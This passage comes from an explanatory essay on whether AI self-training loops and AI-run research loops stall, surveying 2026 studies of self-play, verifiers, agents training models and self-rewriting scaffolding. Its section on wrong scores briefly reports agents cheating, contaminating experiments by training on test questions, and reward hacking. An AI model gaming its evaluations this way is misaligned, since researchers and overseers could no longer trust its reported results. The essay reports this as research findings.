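*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger gap after training a 27B model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 tries, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed as the number of tries grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, and it might narrow further beyond 256 tries.

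Other results are weaker evidence of new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two tries than its base model did with sixteen, but sharpening alone could produce this result. For example, if training raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 20%, the trained model succeeds within two tries 36% of the time, while the base model succeeds within sixteen tries only 28% of the time.

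Long tasks also make it hard to separate sharpening from new ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million tries. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The model can now do something that was practically impossible before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

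*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that training works this way. The researchers checked for 60 basic skills in Qwen3-8B's work as it carried out tasks by typing commands. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, but the set of skills the model used for a given task changed considerably.

Whether training adds abilities also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K in partly pretrained models, but only sharpened models that had already trained on worked solutions. Factual recall looks more like pure sharpening. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models' advantage on trivia questions shrank as the number of attempts per question approached 256, which suggests that training mainly made it easier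 for the models to retrieve facts they already held.

### Evidence from trillion-weight models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, using reference answers but no human-written solutions. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% for a 104-billion-weight model trained in the same way. Fine-tuning the original base model on the first-stage model's shortest correct solutions raised the score to 88.1%, and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. A third stage, meant to teach the model to adjust the length of its reasoning, brought no further gain.

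Tang and colleagues describe an early "discovery" phase followed by a long "sharpening" phase, the reverse of the order Yao and colleagues propose. But Tang's team says the discovery phase unlocks "dormant pathways", which could also describe sharpening. Their benchmark scores are all single-try averages, so they can't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems given hundreds of tries.

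*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes another trillion-weight model. Reinforcement learning costing $2.6 million raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 58.4% to 72.6%. A smaller version also improved, from 48.7% to 65.7%. These scores are averages too, so the gains could reflect new abilities, greater reliability or both.

For small open models, the evidence supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. On familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning with an answer key mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve, and can make them lose some rare solutions. It adds more on unfamiliar tasks and on tasks with many steps, so training against a perfect checker can give at least some models new abilities. It remains unknown how much of the improvement in the leading companies' models is new ability.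 Finding out would require comparing those models before and after reinforcement learning at large k, on problems that are hard to guess and with enough tokens to finish.

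## What has restarted stalled training loops?

If plateaus come from specific flaws in the training method, fixing those flaws should restart a stalled loop. Researchers have tried this in several kinds of loop, sometimes successfully. How much a success counts as evidence against a fundamental limit depends partly on whether the fix added outside information or only made better use of what the loop already had.

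### Self-play in games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its training did not stall. Fixed rules decided every game, and self-play also provided practice of the right difficulty, which many later loops lack. A player facing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, at any skill level.

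*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) identifies this well-matched practice as the key role of self-play. Mathematics lacks it because a prover faces a statement instead of an opponent. If the statement is too hard, every attempt fails, and nothing in the setup produces an easier one. The researchers filled this gap with a set of statements curated by hand. Their model alternated between searching for proofs and training on the proofs it found, a method called expert iteration. Expert iteration worked far better than search alone with the same computing power.

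### Loops that search for proofs

Expert iteration also stalls. In *OptProver* (2026), a proof-writing model gained most in the first round and less in each later one. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that STP's developers blamed such plateaus on how rarely proof attempts succeed. They added a second model, a conjecturer, which writes new statements that the prover can barely prove.

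*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran loops of this kind for longer and found that the conjecturer can also cause a stall. If its reward depends only on difficulty, it learns to write needlessly complicated statements that don't help the prover. The paper's fix adds a third role, the Guide. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each round has four steps.

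1. The prover makes eight attempts at each of 3,323 target problems, and Lean accepts or rejects each proof.
2. For every target still unsolved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem, and the prover attempts that as well.
3. The Guide, which does not change during training, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity.
4. The prover trains on its accepted proofs of the harder problems. The conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies the Guide's score by a difficulty score.

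The difficulty score is 1 minus the prover's success rate, but it is zero if the problem is among the easiest 30% or if every attempt failed. Multiplying it by the Guide's score, which is out of 1, gives the reward before rescaling. If the prover solves a convoluted problem once in eight tries and the Guide scores it 0.2, the reward is 0.875 × 0.2, or about 0.18. If the prover solves a clear problem half the time and the Guide scores it 0.9, the reward is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

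Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of targets solved so far, and estimated that their new method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of their best ordinary reinforcement learning baseline. The new method passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more targets than a 671B model from the same family solved in four tries. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes.

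Most of the improvement seems to come from aiming new problems at unsolved targets. Removing both this targeting and the Guide left the method no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing only the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small difference given that the estimates vary by about 1.1%. The Guide did keep the conjecturer from degenerating. Without it, more than 80% of the new problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets.

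This repair supplied no outside proofs, so it mainly made better use of existing information, but it did rely on other outside help. The targets came from human mathematics, and GPT-5 mini removed those it classified as impossible to prove. GPT-4.1 mini generated 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its output format. People wrote the Guide's scoring instructions after looking for flaws in the conjecturer's output from a long trial run.

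In theory, such loops could go much further. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result assumes that the trained prover meets certain guarantees. It also counts all theorems equally, so a loop could add many convoluted ones without getting closer to solving a problem anyone cares about.

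### The computer-checked mathematics of late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were producing major new results that a computer could check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He found the proof with Claude, and Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In December, a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano,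 proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A computer checked the main theorems (Radar Digital, December 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI systems, with some guidance from a mathematician, can reach results no person had found when a program can check every step. It therefore rules out inferring from small models' plateaus that AI systems can't go beyond existing human knowledge. The proof does not show how much self-training contributed, because Claude could have drawn on human mathematics from pretraining, reinforcement learning, a long search for this particular proof and Alpöge's guidance. It also does not show whether the model would have levelled off with further training.

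### Models that write their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without human-written problems. The model proposes short Python programs and inputs, and Python runs the programs to find the outputs. The model then has to work out a missing output, input or program. A proposed task earns nothing if the attempts to solve it all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the share that succeed. Despite the "zero data" in the paper's title, Python supplies outside information in every round.

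Qwen2.5 coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across coding and mathematics benchmarks. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 steps. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared the 3B and 7B models with their base versions at different numbers of tries per problem. The trained models did better with few tries, while the base models did better with many. This suggests sharpening, although the base models' lead was not statistically significant.

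*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), removes Python as well. This is a different group from the one that studied sharpening. A Challenger model writes mathematics questions, and a Solver model answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the Solver trains only on questions where between three and seven answers match the label. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

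| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues judged the 4B model's labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. This decline is hard to avoid because the Challenger is designed to produce questions that split the Solver's answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

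But bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because Li, He and colleagues (2026) later prolonged the gains in *R-Diverse* while still labelling by majority vote. They attributed the stall to repetition. R-Zero penalises similar wording only within the current batch, so its Challenger can reuse old questions or pose the same problem in new words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues kept a memory of earlier questions, compared questions by the programs that would solve them, and mixed some old questions back into training.

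With these changes, the 4B model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, while R-Zero fell back towards its starting score. The changes didn't supply the model with correct answers, but they did rely on two outside models, one to translate questions into programs and another to measure how similar the programs were.

Neither training on correct answers nor access to search reliably prevented the decline. Huang and colleagues also trained the model from each R-Zero round on human-labelled problems. The 4B model reached 51.3 after the second round, compared with 49.0 from the labelled problems alone, then fell to 49.6 after the third, while an 8B model was still improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learn to use search improved at first, but the 7B model fell from 0.372 to 0.360 after the second round.

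### Filtering out bad tasks

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking the tasks matters more than checking the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and practised predicting their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without errors and printed the same result twice.

With the filter, the model's accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when its reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, including those that rewarded the true output. Those runs had filled up with programs whose output varied between executions, which made the reward uninformative. In a simpler language where every program had one definite output, rewarding the true output without a filter left the model near its starting accuracy.

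The filter adds a little outside information, because running a program shows whether the task has a stable answer. In the runs that rewarded agreement, the Solver never received that answer. A closed loop may therefore need less outside checking than an answer key provides, at least on tasks like this one.

Training still plateaued when collapse was prevented. In the filtered run that rewarded true outputs, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly from stored tasks until step 440, and then stagnated. In another filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were usable by late training. Admitting 5% of the failed programs after step 150 lowered accuracy at step 450 to 42%, compared with 67% under the strict filter. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside, but they didn't test this.

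### Learning from documents

Documents can supply new questions and evidence for the answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two systems that use documents this way. SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents. DARC uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the source document. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time from memory and 90% of the time when given the right page. Training on the answers it gives with the page can improve the answers it gives from memory. When the gap between the two closes, a new document can open another, so this method depends on outside information.

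*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead uses a small set of human-labelled examples to keep a self-play loop from drifting or losing variety.

A model can also learn more from a document by training on its own rewordings of it. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of documents and tested it on questions about them. Training on the original text improved its score by at most 3.5%, while training on the model's rewordings improved it by 16.6%. Each further gain of about the same size required doubling the number of rewordings.

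The method worked less well with anatomy textbooks and exam questions that weren't based on those books. Training on rewordings raised the score by at most 3.0%. Letting the model look up passages during the test raised it by 12.6%, so the books held useful information that the model mostly didn't learn from the rewordings.

### Training the verifier alongside the solver

If a model stops improving because its verifier can't keep up, training both together should help. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three models, a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge, in every round. The Judge scores the Solver's answers, including those to open-ended requests such as creative writing.

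Training the Judge on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the models produced it. Some pairs match the Solver's answer with one from the Challenger, which has not been trained to answer questions. Others match the Solver's one-step answer with one that the models assemble after splitting the question into easier parts.

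These expectations were not always right. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside referee, preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88% of first-round comparisons and about 66% of later ones. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons, but in more than half from the fourth round and 70–80% later. The second kind of label was therefore mostly wrong at first but became useful as the Solver improved.

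A 4B model kept improving through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a related method peaked in round two. The 4B model gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. With a frozen Judge, scores levelled off after about three rounds but finished only 1.7 points lower on the checkable tasks and 4.4 lower on the open-ended ones, so most of the total gain did not depend on training the Judge.

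The "zero data" in this paper's title also needs qualifying, because the Judge began as an off-the-shelf model already trained to score answers, so the loop included outside judgement from the start. The run was also short, with 15 Solver training steps per round and 150 in all. The longest majority-vote runs described earlier peaked after 400 to 600 steps before collapsing.

### Does a better generator make a better student?

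For self-improvement to compound, a better model must also produce better training data for its successor. Kotha and colleagues tested this by keeping the student fixed and changing the generator, the model that reworded its training documents. For an 8B student, replacing a 3B generator with an 8B one raised the score by 3.8%, and moving from 8B to 70B added only 1.2%. Training the generator on the documents first made no clear difference. A round of self-training usually improves a model much less than a ninefold increase in size does, so gains from rewording would probably fade quickly.

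In a larger test for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained new models on equal parts web text and rewordings, using five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to generate the rewordings. The table shows the new models' average benchmark scores.

| Student size | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
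| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Increasing the generator's size from 270M to 1B parameters helped every student model, but larger generators brought no consistent benefit. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar pattern. An 8B generator beat a 3B one, but a 70B generator did no better than the 8B one and sometimes did worse.

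Rewording is easy, though, and the source text already contains the facts. Stronger generators can help with harder tasks. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), a 70B generator produced more useful synthetic documents than a smaller one. In *ChartVerse* (2026), a student model learned more about reading charts from 100,000 examples by a 235B teacher than from 600,000 by a 30B teacher. A stronger prover can find proofs that a weaker one would miss, and those proofs become new training data.

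A stronger model isn't necessarily a better teacher, either. *Ask to Distill* (2026) compared ways of writing practice questions for a coding model. An off-the-shelf stronger model did worse overall than a copy of the student trained to write useful questions. These results make it unlikely that gains compound through rewording, but they don't settle whether gains could compound through solving harder problems or learning to set better ones.

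### Comparing the repairs

| Loop | Where it stalled | What changed | How much further it went | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No stall to repair | Opponent improved with the player | Beyond the best humans | Rules of the game |
| Lean proofs, Bailey and colleagues | 1,346 targets unsolved | Practice aimed at unsolved targets, plus a Guide | Solved almost 10% of them | Targets, proof checker and help with setup |
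| Mathematics questions, Li and colleagues | R-Zero declined after round 3 | Memory of past questions and better comparison | From R-Zero's peak of 49.1 to 52.6 in round 5 | Two models to compare questions |
| Mathematics questions, Huang and colleagues | R-Zero declined after round 3 | Labelled problems after each round | 4B model reached 51.3, then declined | Correct answers |
| Program outputs, Pu and colleagues | Collapse below 1% | Filter on tasks | 67–71%, then stagnation | Python's check of each task |
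| Documents, Kotha and colleagues | Original text added at most 3.5% | Model reworded the text | 16.6% | The documents |
| Mixed tasks, Chu and colleagues | Frozen Judge levelled off after about round 3 | Judge trained too | Gains through round 10 | A Judge trained beforehand |

Several of these stalls ended even though the model kept learning from its own outputs, which is evidence against the idea that such learning was enough to cause them. This doesn't establish that repaired loops can continue indefinitely. The Lean loop still has an estimated ceiling, Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds, and the filtered programming loop had stagnated by the end.

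### The outside-input objection

A defender of the fundamental-limit reading can point to the last column of the table and argue that every repair brings in outside data or human design, so the model only appears to improve itself. The teacher model's worked solutions in the curriculum experiment are an obvious example. Chen and colleagues also describe collapse as the default in self-play when either task filtering or reward grounding fails, and so far people have designed both.

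The objection is right about these experiments, but data and design limit a loop in different ways. Missing facts about the world have to come from outside the loop, whereas a better reward or filter can help a model infer more from what it already has. Someone has to invent that reward or filter, but the mathematics of closed loops doesn't rule out an AI doing so.

The reply is that an AI research system could supply these inputs itself by reading documents, running programs and carrying out experiments to obtain new data. It could also examine a failing loop and change the method. A sufficiently capable model could plausibly write instructions like the ones Bailey and colleagues wrote for the Guide.

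None of these experiments tested that possibility, because people diagnosed each stall and chose the repair. A research system would have to keep diagnosing stalls and finding new repairs as old ones stopped working. Bailey and colleagues expect their fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, since the kinds of practice that help will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the Guide on which practice problems led to solutions. An AI system that could think of such changes, test them and keep the ones that worked would be improving the training method as well as training on its own outputs.

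## Is AI doing AI research the same loop as self-training?

An AI system that repaired its own training method would be running a research loop. According to step 3 of the disputed argument, such a loop is another case of a system learning from its own outputs. The research loop has a lot in common with self-training, but the two differ in what the model produces, how it finds out whether its output is good, and what carries over to the next round.

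### The two loops part by part

| | Closed self-training | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Answers, and sometimes questions | Changes to algorithms, training code and data |
| What decides which to keep | The model's own grades or votes | A measured experiment, such as a training run |
| What the next round inherits | Weights trained on the kept answers | Code, datasets, recorded results and faster use of hardware |
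| Where new information enters | Nowhere, after the original training data | In each experiment, and in any documents or data the system collects |
| Who sets the goal | People | People, so far |

Suppose an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) proposes a new way of adjusting the learning rate and predicts that it will cut training time by 10%. It trains one small model with the old method and another with the new one, and the new method takes 3% longer. That result doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which would have been the only evidence in a closed loop.

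An AI agent that runs a training experiment learns something it could not have learned from its own judgement. A training run is a computation, so its result may already follow from the code and the data, but the agent can't work out that result by reasoning alone.

Mistakes also spread differently in the two loops. A self-trained model that has lost rare solutions generates the training data for its successor. In a research loop, engineers can use the improved code to train the next model from scratch on human text, and they can undo changes that turn out badly. The loops overlap when the research agent produces synthetic training data, because the next model then learns from a model's outputs.

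Small research loops of this kind already work. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online overview with the same title as Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which agents run experiments on a small language model. The agents ran about 700 experiments, found about 20 changes that transferred, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80. AlphaEvolve, which mutates programs and keeps those that score best, made a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster.

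As worded, step 3 is false for research loops that run real experiments, but a weaker version could still be true. The same model proposes every change, so it may run out of ideas, just as small models trained against a perfect checker mostly got better at producing solutions they could already find. An experiment can also measure the wrong thing.

### Anthropic's figures

The case for a difference between the loops draws heavily on Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130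 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Favaro and Clark think was also somewhat high.

One experiment tested Claude's ability to do research, which code volume barely measures. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which may mean that the agents had partly tuned their method to the test.

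Anthropic also tested research judgement. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

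That is real progress, but 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the human had gone wrong at every moment in the set. On 127 other moments, where the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those two scores would win about 42% of comparisons overall.

The 52-fold speedup of training code needs similar caution because, as Favaro and Clark note, it depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't translate into a real-world training speedup. It still allows a fair comparison of models with each other and with people on that one task. Favaro and Clark also report that large gaps remain in models' ability to choose goals, in engineering as well as research.

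### When the score is the wrong score

The objection is that AI research has the same weak-verifier problem as self-training. Salvaggio points out that METR's later estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's progress relies on benchmarks, which favour problems with automatically checkable answers. Getting better at those problems doesn't necessarily bring the other abilities a self-improving system would need. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues from his experience of training models that a lower test loss does not guarantee a model people find more useful, and that a good researcher has to make many ideas work together on many measures.

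Some research decisions also take a long time to check. An agent can test a change on a small model in hours, but finding out whether it helps a leading model may take months and a great deal of computing power, and the small test can be misleading. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and random variation makes one in 40 look like an improvement, about 17 would pass. Retesting those on a different model would remove most of them, but someone has to decide that the retest is worth doing.

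Agents can also cheat. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in preliminary runs, the newest Claude models either gave highly variable results or contaminated the experiment, for example by training on the test questions. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026), researchers asked agents to program other agents that would do well on a hidden test. Most fell short, and some cheated. This is the same reward hacking that led a majority-vote model to answer 0 to everything. An outside experiment makes reward hacking harder but doesn't prevent it, because the agent often has access to the code and data behind its score.

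One test did not use an automatic score. According to R&D World, researchers took the central question from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and open web access. The original authors then graded its work. Salvaggio reports that the agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the research, and did not change course when an approach was plainly fruitless.

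*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes its findings as tentative and outlines plans for a larger sample and newer models. It acknowledges that its researchers are known for a particular position in this debate, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. The original authors may also favour their own approach to a question, although that wouldn't explain why agents persisted with approaches that had failed.

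### Agents that train other models

Lim and colleagues looked for the same failure in a setting where the agents got reliable scores. They analysed 1,338 attempts from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a base model. The attempts covered three agent frameworks (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode), four base models and seven target tests. In 900 attempts the agent carried out at least one training run, for 5,111 runs in all.

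The researchers separated strategy from execution. Strategy meant the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Execution covered everything else, such as learning rates, formatting and bug fixes. An agent that never changes its first strategy can fall short in two ways:

total gap = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − score reached).

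For example, suppose the best strategy could reach 80%, the agent's strategy could reach 65%, and the agent reaches 60%. Better tuning can recover only 5 points of the 20-point gap, because the other 15 come from the choice of strategy.

The agents executed competently and improved on the base model in every test. But they changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs. Their first choice of training method also depended more on the agent than on the task. In the attempts that could be classified, Claude Code began by updating all the model's weights 72% of the time, while Codex CLI began 90% of the time with a less compute-intensive method that trains a small add-on.

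The 2.1% figure is probably too low, because the researchers could identify the data source in only 1,801 of the 4,344 runs where it applied. Sticking with a strategy can also be sensible when there's only time for five or six runs. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Lim and colleagues tried to get an agent to switch strategies. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to train a small Qwen model, and ran each version three times on school arithmetic, programming and competition mathematics.

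First the researchers gave the agent more experience, in the form of a journal, a library of advice from open-source training projects, and a second agent, the evaluator, that diagnosed each trained model. With these, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the base model and Qwen's own finished version, up from 49%. In three runs the researchers examined closely, it adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead produced 14 variants of ordinary fine-tuning.

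More thinking didn't help much either. On arithmetic, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could easily be chance.

Human advice before training changed which strategy the agent chose, but the agent still stuck to its choice. A single instruction to switch strategies partway through improved results on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points over letting the agent continue on its own from the same point with the same remaining budget. When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its plan every time.

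This comparison is biased in the human's favor because it used one past run per test, and the researchers chose both when to switch strategies and which new one to use. It does show that a better strategy was available to the agent, and that the agent could carry it out when told to. The experiments used Opus 4.6 because newer models were less reliable in this setup, so the results can't show whether newer models still get stuck in this way.

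These runs levelled off for a different reason from most closed self-training loops. The agent had accurate scores and had recorded in its journal that the current approach had stopped working, but it didn't act on this information. The closest parallel is reinforcement learning with an answer key, where a model can't be rewarded for a method it never tries. To address this, Lim and colleagues propose making "continue or switch" an explicit choice after each evaluation and training agents on pairs of runs that show which choice did better.

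Agents can sometimes improve the training algorithm itself. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents ten research codebases and four hours on a graphics processor to find a better algorithm. They did not succeed reliably, and their success depended heavily on how much reasoning they could do.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

An agent can also improve itself while its model stays fixed, by changing its scaffolding (or harness), which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The reported gains look impressive over a few rounds. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* lists Self-Harness, which raised three models' scores on held-out command-line tasks by 14 to 21 points, and Agentic Harness Engineering, which improved from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten iterations. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes a Weco AI research agent that rewrote itself for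 eight days and beat a version experts had hand-tuned for two years. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes such systems as bounded, verifiable loops that work within objectives set by people.

A recent example is *Recursa*, a system from Alibaba that keeps a store of instructions, skills and notes on past failures (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the model attempts the training tasks, diagnoses what went wrong and edits the store, keeping an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. The researchers tested the system on a simulated law firm with 9,288 files. A task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion in its rubric. One lesson the system learned was that a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from seeking other buyers, may appear under the heading "Exclusivity".

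| Model and version | Training tasks passed | Test tasks passed | Test criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no learning | 32.0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| After studying the files | 34.7% | 33.0% | 78.9% |
| One learner | 34.7% | 43.0% | 78.8% |
| Several learners | 48.7% | 55.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, no learning | 35.3% | 35.0% | 83.2% |
| After studying the files | 37.3% | 34.0% | 80.5% |
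| One learner | 30.0% | 37.0% | 77.7% |
| Several learners | 47.3% | 46.0% | 84.4% |

The gains on the 100 test tasks are large for a system whose weights never changed. Much of the improvement came from completing answers that were already nearly right, since the share of criteria met rose by only one to four points. Dividing the training tasks among several learners and merging their edits worked much better than using a single learner.

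The loop seems to have stopped improving quickly, though. Zhu and colleagues planned five rounds, but the DeepSeek result in the table comes from the second and the Qwen result from the first, presumably because later rounds did no better. The loop also had outside help from the rubrics, applied by a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max. Zhu and colleagues leave improving the model and the harness to future work, so *Recursa* isn't yet evidence about a system that improves all its parts.

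*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) explains why some levelling off is unavoidable. If a system starts at 60% on a test, keeps only improvements and can't score above 100%, it can gain at most 40 points in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The same limit applies to improvements made by human engineers. It applies only to that test, and the system could still do better on a harder one.

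The paper's other results depend more on the system. If the set of edits an agent can reach is fixed, its gains must slow. The gains can avoid slowing only if the set grows, for example because the agent has built a new tool, and even then a fixed model eventually limits them. Choosing the best of several agents can't beat the best agent's ceiling. A majority vote could, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Agents from one model family failed together so often that the majority was wrong on 23 of 55 tasks.

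Gains levelled off across 401 sessions of real work with agents, but they also levelled off across 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that self-improvement in particular has hit a limit.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that models now help build their successors, but he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". In his view, an intelligence explosion needs a closed, self-amplifying loop that keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects losses partly because only a narrow range of research can be automated. He also expects each added agent to help less, because similar models have similar ideas and people have to direct them, and he thinks companies won't give AI systems billions of dollars of computing for experiments that run without people.

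He illustrates the second of these problems, directing many agents, with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 90% and s at 10, the overall speedup is about 5.3. If AI did its 90% instantly, the speedup would still be only 10, because the other 10% would take as long as before. Favaro and Clark have seen this at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

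Their best reply to Lambert is that the human share may not stay fixed. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the ceiling doubles from 10 to 20. They argue that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and that models may acquire research taste as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is some evidence for this, though Lim and colleagues' agents got stuck, which is evidence against it, at least for older models.

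Lambert also underestimated progress in 2026. He found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Still, a computer-checkable proof is about as narrow and measurable as research gets, so it fits his view that automation works best on such problems. A reader who replied to Interconnects expects better models to write better and better synthetic data, starting with mathematics. That would turn the research loop back into self-training, but larger generators have so far improved training data only on some tasks.

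### The introspection threshold

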